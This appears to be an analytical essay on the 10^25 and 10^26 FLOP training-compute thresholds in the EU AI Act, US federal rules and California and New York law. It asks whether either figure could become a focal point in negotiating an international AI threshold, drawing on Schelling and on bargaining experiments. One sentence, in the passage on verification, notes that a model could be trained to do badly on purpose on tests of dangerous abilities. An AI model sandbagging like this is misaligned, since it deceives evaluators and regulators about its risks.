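# 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP as reference figures in negotiating an international AI threshold

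## What the two figures measure and which laws contain them

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Governments have begun to use this total to decide which models need special rules, and the figures 10^25 and 10^26 recur in their legal texts. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those trained with more than 10^25 operations. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 and President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report on models above 10^26. California and New York have since put 10^26 into state law.

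An international agreement on the most advanced AI would probably need a figure of this kind as well, because states that agree to report, inspect or limit large training runs have to define which runs count as large. No government has publicly opened talks on such an agreement. If talks do begin, the negotiators will already know the two figures. Either figure could become a focal point, an outcome on which parties converge because each expects the others to expect it. It could also act as an anchor, a number that pulls later offers towards itself because people saw it first. The strength of these effects depends partly on what the figures count, how far apart they really are and how lawmakers arrived at them. The evidence on these points comes from legal texts, negotiating drafts and statements by officials, and there is little of it on why lawmakers chose these numbers.

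### Counting the operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one calculation on two decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as many. Both figures are total numbers of operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares such a total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is a separate quantity, measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. The two are easy to confuse, and a footnote in Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024), an early and detailed account of the European rules, describes the 10^25 figure as a measure of processing speed.

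For large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, a rule of thumb yields the total from two facts about the model. The first is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model that training sets. The second is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes during training. For every token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to produce a prediction. Working out how each parameter should change to reduce the error takes about four more. Hence:

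training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the European figure. To reach 10^26, the developer could make the model ten times larger and keep the same text, but would more plausibly enlarge both by a factor of about 3.2, to some 320 billion parameters and 54 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, comes to about 3.8 × 10^25, between the two figures. Small models fall far below both. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes 7.5 × 10^22, less than a hundredth of the European figure.

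A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware use. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025) describes this method alongside one based on the model's architecture. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the running time and by the speed the chips actually achieve. One worked example equates 370,000 hours on an H100, a leading Nvidia chip of 2023, with 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.7 million chip-hours and 10^26 about 57 million. A company with 10,000 such chips would finish the smaller run in 24 days and the larger one in almost eight months. It would need 100,000 chips to finish the larger one in 24 days.

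At an illustrative two dollars per chip-hour, renting the chips alone would cost about 11 million dollars for 10^25 FLOP and 114 million for 10^26. Real projects also pay for staff, data and failed attempts. The European Commission's Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, puts the cost of training at the European threshold at tens of millions of euros. For models near that threshold, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate of 70 to 290 million dollars for Google's Gemini Ultra and a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-4 cost well over 100 million.

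The gap looks smaller when compared with the growth of the field. The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to research cited in the same article. At that pace, the compute used in the largest training runs grows tenfold in about a year and a half. Two legislatures could therefore have had the same kind of model in mind but chosen different powers of ten because one was looking at present models and the other at the next generation.

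Laws and published estimates differ on what to include in the total. Published estimates usually count only the final pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from a broad mass of data. The AI Act's total is cumulative, so it also includes fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks or behaviour) and the compute used to generate artificial training data. Biden's order counted operations on whole numbers as well as decimals, but it referred only to the computing power used to train a model, without listing what to include. If the US Department of Commerce had read that phrase as covering only pre-training, the real gap between the two laws would have been more than tenfold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard for measuring training compute. If negotiators adopted a number without its counting rule, the parties could disagree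 about which models it covers.

### Triggers and ceilings

Every figure in the laws described below triggers legal duties. Once a model passes it, the developer must do something, such as notify an authority or test the model for dangerous abilities, but may continue training. A ceiling is a figure above which training is prohibited. Some policy proposals use both, attaching light duties to a lower figure and banning the development or deployment of models above a higher one. These bans have narrow exceptions, for instance for a multinational consortium that works on AI safety or for models with strong evidence of safety.

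The same number has different consequences as a trigger than as a ceiling. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A trigger of 10^25 would require OpenAI to file documents and run evaluations for such a model, while a ceiling of 10^25 would have prohibited training it. If a legislature sets a trigger too low, it imposes some needless paperwork and can correct the number later, but a ceiling set too low blocks products and research from the start. A government's acceptance of 10^25 or 10^26 as a reporting line is therefore weak evidence of what it would accept as a limit.

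### Why lawmakers count compute, and what the count misses

The main advantage of using compute is that a developer knows before training ends, and usually before it starts, whether a model will cross a threshold. Developers have to reserve chips months ahead and calculate the total compute as part of their planning. The AI Act relies on this by requiring a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of when the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Capability tests cannot give such early warning because evaluators need a finished or nearly finished model.

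Compute also tracks ability, on average. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and the size of its prediction errors. Practical skills improve less smoothly. Smaller versions of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, could hardly do arithmetic, and performance rose well above chance only at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring, since a test that gives credit only for exact answers hides gradual improvement. The distinction may matter little to a regulator, because someone who uses a model to find a flaw in a bank's software cares whether it works and sees no partial progress until it does.

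Outsiders can also check the number, which may matter more for a treaty than either of these properties. Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, and an inspector could use those records to work out the size of a training run without seeing the model. Test results are much harder to verify. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that scores shift with small changes in the wording of a question, that evaluators use competing tests for the same skill, and that a developer could train a model to do badly on purpose on a test of dangerous abilities. Compute is also expensive, so a high figure spares universities and small firms, and they need no exemption.

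However, compute is a crude measure of danger, because some worrying systems need very little of it. When researchers changed MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules, to look for toxic ones, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of proteins, used minimal compute compared with large language models. Biden's order dealt with this by setting a separate, much lower figure for models trained mainly on biological data, but an inspector may have no easy way to establish how much of a training set was biological.

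Total training compute can also be a misleading measure of what general models can do. According to estimates collected in the article, fine-tuning, better prompts and access to tools can improve a finished model as much as a five- to thirtyfold increase in training compute. The American figure is ten times the European one, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and then given these improvements may match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP without them. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when it responds, which doesn't add to the training total. Algorithms become more efficient over time, so the same ability needs less and less compute.

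Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at the firm Cravath, argue in *Beyond FLOPs* that any law with a compute threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, because several techniques lower the operation count. Mixture-of-experts models send each piece of input through only part of the network. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, which can transfer strong abilities with a fraction of the original compute. Griffin, a Google DeepMind design, performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. The lawyers add that a threshold may distort research, because developers might favour designs that need fewer operations, or stop training just below the threshold and release a more error-prone model as a result.

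The claim about misclassification is hard to dispute, and defenders of compute thresholds largely grant it. The claim about distortion is more speculative. A company would have to value avoiding reporting duties more than having a better model, and the duties in current laws look too light for that where the leading firms compete on quality. How accurate the figure must be depends on its use. As a first filter, compute can be approximate, because a wrongly caught developer loses some time and a regulator can add a way to include dangerous models that fall below the line. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends it only in this role, together with capability tests and a power to change the number. A ceiling would have to be much more accurate, because developers on the wrong side of it could not correct the error by filing more paperwork.

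### How 10^25 entered EU law

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified AI by its uses and contained no compute figure. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position in December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT, and left the treatment of general-purpose systems to later rules. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to place duties on all foundation models, the large models on which others build their products. In autumn 2023 the Spanish presidency of the Council tried to merge the two positions by creating a class of models with "systemic risk", so negotiators needed a way to decide which models belonged in it.

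The first threshold to appear in the available drafts was 10^26. It is in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a presidency note of 28 November 2023 to the member states' ambassadors, which misprints the figure as "10~26". Biden had signed his executive order, which contains the same number, 29 days earlier. The note's definition of a floating-point operation also matches the order's word for word. The drafters most likely copied both the number and the definition from the order, although the note gives no source for either.

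Nine days later the figure was ten times lower. On 7 December, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a report by the news site Euractiv that the compromise text automatically placed models above 10^25 FLOP in the systemic class. Kutterer, who worked from a leaked presidency text of the same date, gives the same number. The negotiators reached political agreement on 8 December. According to Kutterer, a Commission paper also guided the result. As of January 2024, that paper was not public, nor was any argument it contained for the lower figure.

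The drafts suggest that 10^25 was chosen so that the systemic class would include the most advanced existing models. The November note meant the class for models with abilities equal to or beyond those of the most advanced models so far. A threshold of 10^26 would have covered none of them, since GPT-4's training compute was about a fifth of that amount, while 10^25 covered GPT-4 and little else. In a statement the day after the agreement, the legal scholar Hacker (2023) counted GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two others above 10^25, and he thought the threshold too high. The Commission's remarks at the time fit this reading. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, a second-hand account of a press briefing after the deal, reports that officials said they chose the criterion to include important generative models. They did not specify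 which existing models it covered and left that assessment to the companies.

Later official explanations concern the threshold's purpose more than its value. The European Commission says in its questions and answers that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also quote a Commission help page, which says that the capabilities of models above the threshold "are not yet well enough understood". Either explanation would support 3 × 10^25 or 8 × 10^24 FLOP equally well. No official has publicly explained why the threshold is a round power of ten, though roundness itself was probably part of the appeal.

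Article 51 of the final law places a general-purpose model in the systemic class if it has "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that it does once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply to any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever its headquarters are.

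The provider may contest the classification by arguing that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains. The Commission considers, among other things, how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a developer barely over it has a better chance than one far above it. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model counts as systemic from the moment it met the condition. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its abilities or reach have an equivalent impact, for example because it has very many users. Because models above the threshold can escape the classification and models below it can receive it, the European figure is a weaker precedent for a treaty threshold than its precision suggests.

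The duties for new general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by then, they apply from 2 August 2027. The Commission can change the figure by a delegated act, which it adopts itself and which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The November draft provided for implementing acts, over which the member states have more say, so the final text moved power over the figure towards the Commission. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads Article 51(3) as a duty to update the threshold when necessary, but Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update by April 2026.

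### How 10^26 entered US federal policy

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110*, dated 30 October 2023, used 10^26 operations as an interim reporting threshold. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing powerful "dual-use" models, meaning broadly trained models that could pose serious risks to security or public health. The companies had to describe their training plans, state who held the finished model and how they protected it, and hand over the results of safety tests. Section 4.2(b) directed the Secretary to define which models this covered and to revise the definition regularly. Until the Secretary defined them, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with more than 10^23 if its training data were primarily biological sequences.

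The same provision set a third interim figure, for hardware. Companies had to report any computing cluster in a single data centre, with fast internal connections, that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster, running without interruption at that rate, could train a model at the 10^26 reporting threshold in a little under twelve days. At the efficiency that real training runs achieve, it would take closer to a month. A cluster of this capacity would need roughly 100,000 H100 chips, an enormous installation for 2023.

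Section 4.2 gives no reason for any of these figures. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn likewise write that the EU and US regulators adopted different thresholds without explaining the rationale. The order's aim is still fairly easy to guess from the models of the day. Several policy proposals had called for a first threshold above the compute of anything already deployed, with 10^26 or 10^27 as examples, so that the rules would apply only to future systems. The order matches those proposals. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports no known model above 10^26 at the time of its writing. The threshold in the final European text is low enough to include GPT-4, while the American figure is five times GPT-4's compute.

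International texts from the same week contained no compute figure. On the day Biden signed the order, the leaders of the G7 countries, including the United States, agreed on a code of conduct for developers of "the most advanced AI systems". They did not define that phrase in terms of compute, although the United States now had a figure for domestic use. For its AI Safety Summit, which began on 1 November, the British government defined frontier AI by comparison with the best existing models.

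The interim 10^26 threshold stayed in place until Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls, had proposed a rule to make the reporting duty a standing requirement, but it had not issued a final rule by the time of the revocation. Later that January, Executive Order 14179 directed agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or withdraw anything that conflicted with the new policy.

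The 10^26 figure appeared in federal rules once more in January 2025, when the bureau published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion days before the change of president. The framework set worldwide controls on the export of advanced chips. It also required a licence to export the weights (the trained parameters) of certain closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, whereas Biden's order had used the figure for a reporting duty. In May 2025 the bureau announced that it would rescind the framework and would not enforce it.

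Another American rule uses the European figure of 10^25 FLOP. Since 2 January 2025, the Treasury Department has restricted US investment in Chinese companies that work on AI and other sensitive technologies. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, the rule prohibits certain transactions involving AI systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or more than 10^24 if the data are primarily biological, and requires investors to notify the Treasury of certain others above 10^23. The prohibition applies only to the investment, so 10^25 is not a ceiling on training here either.

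The EU and the United States have each considered or used both figures. The EU came within days of adopting 10^26, the figure in the Council's draft of November 2023, and the US Treasury rule applies 10^25 where the concern is Chinese capability. Neither side therefore seems deeply committed to its domestic figure. Governments seem to have chosen whichever power of ten covered the models they were targeting.

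### How 10^26 entered state law

In February 2024, about three months after Biden's order, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California. The bill adopted 10^26 and, after amendment, covered a model only if the computing power used to train it was also worth more than $100 million at the start of training. A covered model that someone fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have counted as a new covered model. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have had the power to update the thresholds.

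The cost test continues to single out developers who spend heavily, whereas a fixed number of operations comes within reach of more developers as chips become cheaper per operation. At the illustrative two dollars per chip-hour used above, 10^26 operations cost 114 million dollars, so the two tests would at first have described nearly the same training run. As prices fell, the cost test would have become harder to meet than the compute test, and the law would no longer have covered a developer who trained a 10^26 model for less than the cost threshold.

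The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected to its method, writing that smaller and more specialised models could be as dangerous as the large ones it singled out, or more so. Exactly a year later he signed its successor, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which kept the 10^26 threshold and has applied since January 2026. SB 53 replaces the cost test with a revenue test, which determines the extent of a developer's duties. All developers of models above 10^26 FLOP have safety and transparency duties, and those with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue have additional ones, such as publishing a company-wide framework for handling catastrophic risks.

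Nobody involved seems to have defended 10^26 as the correct value. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, endorsed the bill and called the figure "an acceptable starting point", but warned that it might miss some powerful models. A critic quoted by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn called it an arbitrary proxy. The law states that models behind the frontier may also pose catastrophic risks and may need further legislation. It requires the California Department of Technology to assess the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027, taking account of technical developments and of "widely accepted national and international standards". A treaty could therefore also influence California's law. If countries agreed on a different number, the law would give state officials a reason to recommend it.

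New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027. As signed, it combines 10^26 with the $100 million cost test from SB 1047. It also covers models that a developer has distilled from a model meeting both tests, which SB 53 does not. A bill in Arizona, HB 4098, uses the same criteria. Other states, including Colorado, Utah and Texas, regulate particular uses of AI and set no compute threshold. Colorado's 2024 law, for example, covers systems that help to decide on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Among American legislatures, 10^26 has therefore spread only to bills about catastrophic risk from the largest models.

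| Instrument | Figure (FLOP) | What it triggers | Status in late 2026 | Who can change the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Rebuttable presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, evaluate and reduce risks | In force; duties for new models apply since August 2025 | European Commission, by delegated act |
| US Executive Order 14110, section 4.2(b) | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 | Secretary of Commerce, while the order stood |
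| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | Export licence for the weights of certain closed models | Not enforced; rescission announced in May 2025 | Department of Commerce |
| US Treasury rule on outbound investment | 10^25; 10^24 for mainly biological data; 10^23 for notification | Prohibition or notification of certain investments in Chinese AI companies | In effect since January 2025 | Treasury Department, by new rule |
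| California SB 1047 | 10^26 and a compute cost above $100 million | Safety duties for developers | Never law; vetoed in September 2024 | Frontier Model Division, had the bill passed into law |
| California SB 53 | 10^26; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety and transparency duties | In force since January 2026 | State legislature; Department of Technology assesses the definition |
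| New York RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | 10^26 and a compute cost above $100 million, or distillation from such a model | Safety and reporting duties | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 | State legislature |

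## Whether a number already in law can serve as a focal point

The lawmakers who chose 10^25 and 10^26 gave almost no reasons. A number can still settle a negotiation without a good argument behind it, and the economist Thomas Schelling explained how in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The evidence for his theory comes from bargaining experiments, mostly with small sums of money, and from older negotiations in which a number spread from one government to many.

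### Schelling's theory

Schelling (1980) starts with a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store without having agreed on a meeting place. The husband cannot simply predict where his wife will go, because she will go wherever she predicts he will go. They need a place that each finds obvious and is sure the other finds obvious too. Schelling called such a place a focal point and extended the term to borders, prices and shares of a cost. Unlike an anchor, a focal point works only through what each party expects of the others.

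Schelling tried a series of puzzles on what he admitted was an unscientific sample. When 42 people had to name heads or tails and match a partner, 36 chose heads. When people had to pick a place and time to meet a stranger in New York, a majority chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. In a puzzle that bears directly on compute thresholds, respondents had to name an amount of money, which they would receive only if everyone named the same amount. Of 41 people, 12 named a million dollars, 26 named some other power of ten, and three named anything else. People looking for a common number evidently turn to powers of ten, but they still need some other way to settle on the same power.

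A focal point must be both prominent and unique. A couple separated in a store cannot count on meeting at the lost-and-found if the store has several. When Schelling asked people to choose a meeting place on a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one. Prominence also depends on who is choosing. Only mathematicians would expect to meet at the centre of gravity of an irregular area, and California lawmakers would probably think of 10^26 sooner than EU officials would.

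Schelling argued that focal points matter even when negotiators can talk, as diplomats can, and so have less need to guess. Negotiators usually face a range of outcomes that each side would accept rather than go without a deal. Anywhere inside that range, at least one side would give more ground if it had to, and the other side often knows this, so their interests alone do not determine where they stop. A negotiator who has demanded 60 per cent and retreats to 50 can hold firm there, but one who retreats to 49 will look ready to go further. The stopping place need not be fair, as long as no other place to stop is equally obvious.

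Suppose a state first proposed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and then offered 8 × 10^25. If the others asked for 7 × 10^25, it would have no ready reason to refuse. If it offered 10^25 instead, it could point to a law in force and refuse to go lower.

Schelling's evidence for open bargaining is less rigorous than his evidence from the puzzles. He mentions car salesmen who quote $2,507.63 and soon settle for $2,500. He also notes that the governments funding UNRRA, the United Nations relief agency of the 1940s, considered many formulas for their contributions before settling on 1 per cent of gross national product. Schelling acknowledges that the United States preferred that formula, so it is unclear whether the round number or American influence explains the outcome. He also suspected that skilled negotiators do much of their work before talks begin, by framing the problem so that the obvious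 outcome suits them. A government that writes a figure into law years before a treaty may do the same unintentionally.

### The argument applied to 10^25 and 10^26

Applied to a treaty threshold, the theory has four premises:

1. The parties prefer some agreement to none.
2. Many different numbers would be acceptable to all of them.
3. One of those numbers is conspicuous to every party.
4. Each party knows that the others see it too.

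If all four hold, each state expects the others to settle on the conspicuous number, and the concessions stop there.

Whether the leading AI states would prefer some agreement to none is unknown and probably depends on how the number is used. A reporting threshold would add little work for companies that already report under European or Californian law. But a ceiling could stop a country's best developers from training their next model, and a government that expects those developers to stay ahead might prefer no deal to any ceiling. Schelling's argument would not apply in that case, because a conspicuous number helps only parties that are trying to agree on one.

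There is better evidence that many numbers would be acceptable, at least for a trigger, because officials in both the EU and the United States have worked with both figures. A state would be much less flexible about a ceiling. At the growth rate of 2010 to 2024, a ceiling at 10^25 instead of 10^26 would have set developers back about a year and a half in scale. If a state cares enough about that delay, the range of numbers acceptable to all parties may be narrow or empty.

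The weakest premise is that one number stands out, since both figures are powers of ten in current law. The European figure applies to any company that sells in the EU, while the American one applies to developers in California, where several of the leading companies have their headquarters. A negotiator could make a respectable case that either is the natural choice. Schelling thought that a proposal can keep shaping expectations even if the other side rejects it, provided nobody makes a rival claim that creates ambiguity, but in this case a rival claim already exists.

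He also concluded that agreements reached with little communication need terms that differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. His example is poison gas in the Second World War. "No gas" was simple, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions of how much, where and against whom. Compute thresholds differ only in degree. 10^25 stands out from 1.3 × 10^25 because it is round and already in law, but the contrast is much fainter than the one between some gas and none. A treaty equivalent to "no gas" would ban all new training rather than set a threshold.

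The remaining premise, that negotiators would all know the number, is sound. The laws are public, and negotiators on this subject would read them first. Chinese officials have a particular reason to know 10^25, because it appears in the US Treasury's investment rule. But every delegation would know both 10^25 and 10^26, and would know that the others could point to the alternative.

### Two states and two numbers

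A simple game illustrates how a second reference figure can affect negotiations. Two states, A and B, each write down 10^25 or 10^26 without knowing what the other writes. If they match, that number becomes the threshold. State A does better with the higher figure and State B with the lower one, but both prefer either figure to no agreement. The payoffs are invented, since estimating what particular states would really gain is a separate and harder problem.

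| | B writes 10^26 | B writes 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| A writes 10^26 | A gets 3, B gets 2 | Both get 0 |
| A writes 10^25 | Both get 0 | A gets 2, B gets 3 |

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither state can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The states are in equilibrium if both write 10^26 or if both write 10^25. In a mixed equilibrium, each state chooses between the two numbers at random with fixed odds. Game theorists often use the mixed equilibrium as a benchmark for players who have no reason to expect one matching outcome over the other.

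To find the odds, let p be the probability that A writes 10^26. State B then expects 2p from writing 10^26 and 3(1 − p) from writing 10^25. It is willing to randomise only if the two are equal:

2p = 3(1 − p), so p = 0.6

By the same reasoning, B writes its favourite, 10^25, with probability 0.6. The states match on 10^26 with probability 0.6 × 0.4 and on 10^25 with probability 0.4 × 0.6, so they match with a total probability of 0.48. The other 52% of the time they get nothing. Each state's expected payoff is 1.2.

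A second conspicuous number can hurt even the state that prefers it. If only 10^25 were conspicuous, the states would agree on it, and A, which prefers 10^26, would receive 2. If 10^26 were equally conspicuous, A's expected payoff would drop to 1.2.

Agreement becomes less likely as the states care more about which number is chosen. If agreement on its preferred number is worth L to a state and agreement on the other is worth S, the chance of agreement in the mixed equilibrium is 2LS/(L + S)². With payoffs of 3 and 1 it falls to 37.5 per cent, and with 10 and 1 to about 17 per cent. This is another reason to expect less from a focal point when the number is a ceiling.

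In real talks, a mismatch would usually mean delay, since the parties can meet again. If each attempt were independent and had the same odds of success, A and B would agree within three attempts in 86 per cent of cases. But a state that knows it will get another chance has less to lose by insisting on its own number, so the odds would not stay the same.

Schelling tried a game with the same payoffs, using heads and tails in place of the two figures. Heads gave player A three dollars and player B two, and tails the reverse. Of 22 people in each role, 16 in role A and 15 in role B chose heads. A random pair, one from each role, would match 58 per cent of the time, ten percentage points above the rate in the mixed equilibrium. Most people in role B apparently accepted the smaller prize because people usually say "heads or tails" in that order, a custom with no equivalent for 10^25 and 10^26.

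### The midpoint

Schelling noticed that negotiators often end a dispute by splitting the difference. If two states chose a midpoint between 10^25 and 10^26, neither would have to adopt the other's figure, but the midpoint depends on the scale. On an ordinary scale, it is the average, 5.5 × 10^25. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps multiply by equal amounts, it is 10^25.5, or about 3.2 × 10^25.

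The logarithmic midpoint, about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, has the better claim as a compromise. Each state moves by the same factor, about 3.2, and because training compute for large models grows exponentially, each also concedes the same amount of time, around nine months at the growth rate of 2010 to 2024. At the ordinary midpoint, 5.5 × 10^25, the state that wanted 10^25 moves by a factor of 5.5 and the other by a factor of only about 1.8. The choice would affect existing models such as Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and so is above the logarithmic midpoint but below the ordinary one. A state that wanted 10^26 would therefore have reason to argue for the ordinary midpoint, and the delegations could end up having to compromise between the two midpoints.

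The geometric midpoint between 10^25 and 10^26, about 3.2 × 10^25, is not conspicuous in itself. Negotiators would probably round it to 3 × 10^25, which appeared in California's vetoed SB 1047 as the threshold for fine-tuned models, but that is a weak precedent. A midpoint appeals because it treats the parties evenly, and experiments suggest that this appeal is strong. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020), a survey of the field, describes a three-option game with players from the United States and India. One option favoured the first player, one favoured the second, and one gave both the same amount. When no other option was made to stand out, players chose the equal one most often. When the experimenters made one of the unequal options prominent, Indian players chose it more often than Americans did. Culture may therefore affect how well a cue works,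 which is a further reason for caution about a global negotiation.

### How well cues work in experiments

Schelling's results hold when players have no stake in which option they settle on. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested his informal puzzles in controlled experiments on pure coordination, where every match pays both players the same. According to the survey, later researchers have widely replicated and extended these findings.

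A small difference in payoffs can cancel most of a focal point's effect. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) had pairs of people try to choose the same one of two Chicago skyscrapers, one of which, the Sears Tower, was much more famous. When a match paid each player $100, 90 per cent of 60 people chose the Sears Tower, so a random pair would have matched 82 per cent of the time. When a match instead paid one player $100 and the other $101, with the building determining who got more, only 60 per cent of 99 people chose the Sears Tower, and a random pair would have matched about half the time.

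They found the same with options called X and Y. With equal payoffs of $5, 76 per cent chose X, the more prominent label, and the expected matching rate was 64 per cent. When one player would get $5 and the other a little or a lot more, the results were as follows:

| Payoffs on a match | Share choosing X | Expected matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
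| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

The 38 per cent is surprisingly low, because choosing at random would have produced 50. When the payoffs differed by ten cents, the players whom X favoured chose it less often than the players it disadvantaged, so the two sides often failed to match because they deferred to each other. With larger gaps, most players on both sides chose the option that paid them more. Isoni and Sugden (2025), in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, likewise found that players sometimes decline an advantage that a cue offers them. Foreign ministries seem unlikely to defer in this way, but it seems entirely plausible that each would hold out for the figure that favours it.

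A different design gave more encouraging results. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) showed two players a nine-by-nine grid with a base for each player and discs worth money between the bases. Each player claimed discs without seeing the other's claims. If both claimed the same disc, both got nothing; otherwise each kept what they had claimed. The simplest games had two discs, one nearer to each base. Distance didn't matter under the rules, but "take the one near you" is an easy principle for both players to follow. The researchers compared these games with layouts in which neither disc was nearer to either player, and measured the share of the available money that a random pair could expect to secure.

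| Values of the two discs | With a nearness cue | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% | 47% |
| 6 and 5 | 65% | 49% |
| 8 and 3 | 51% | 46% |
| 10 and 1 | 37% | 35% |

Nearness still helped when the discs differed in value, but its effect shrank as that difference grew and was negligible at 10 to 1. The 3-to-2 payoffs in the game between A and B fall between those in the second and third rows. If states behaved like these players, a single legal precedent might raise the chance of a match by five to sixteen percentage points.

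The two experiments differ mainly in how they present the task. In the skyscraper and X-Y games, players had to pick the same option from a list, whereas in the grid game they divided up things they could claim. A compute threshold looks more like the first task, because the states need a single common number and can't divide it between them. A wider treaty that also covered inspections, chip exports and funding would give negotiators more to divide and might be closer to the grid game.

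Researchers have studied rival cues much less, though these are the central problem for 10^25 and 10^26. The survey describes one early card experiment that comes close to testing them. Two players shared £10 if they pooled four aces and together demanded no more than that amount. When each held two aces, an equal split and a split by aces both gave each player £5, and 95 per cent demanded £5. When one player held three aces and the other held one, a split by aces instead gave them £7.50 and £2.50, and only about half the players in either role still asked for £5. Among those with three aces, 24 per cent asked for £6, a round number between £5 and £7.50. People who see two reasonable answers sometimes choose a round number between them, which mildly supports a rounded midpoint.

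### From the laboratory to a negotiation

In most of these games, players decide once, without communicating, and risk only a few dollars. Diplomats consult their capitals, make counter-offers for months and can trade one issue against another. The experiments are most useful as evidence of what a cue does on its own, and they suggest that it may not help much when the parties disagree about which outcome is best. The survey by Isoni and colleagues cites a further experiment that separated the effect of this disagreement from that of inequality. One player earned more whichever option the pair chose, so the payoffs were unequal but neither player had a reason to resist either option. Pairs agreed more often than in games where each player preferred a different option. This suggests that states could accept a treaty threshold that benefits some of them more than others, provided they do not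 also disagree over which number to choose.

Higher stakes do not seem to make cues more effective when interests differ. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied the payments from a tenth of the usual amount to three times that amount. Larger sums improved coordination when both players had the same interests but made no difference when they did not. The sums were tiny compared with what a state would have at stake, but the result does not support the idea that importance alone leads people to the obvious answer. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, found that cues also had only small effects when players knew their own payoffs but not their partner's, which is a negotiator's usual position.

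Some features of diplomacy should make it easier to settle on a focal point. Delegations negotiate as teams, and teams of two choose the focal option more often than individuals do, especially when the difference in payoffs is small. Communication helps much more. In an experiment with payoffs of 600 and 200 points, pairs reached the first player's favourite outcome 19 per cent of the time when neither could communicate and 96 per cent of the time when the first player could send one non-binding message. A government that proposed its own legal figure before anyone else spoke might have some of that advantage, although the second player in the experiment could not reply, as the other side in a negotiation would.

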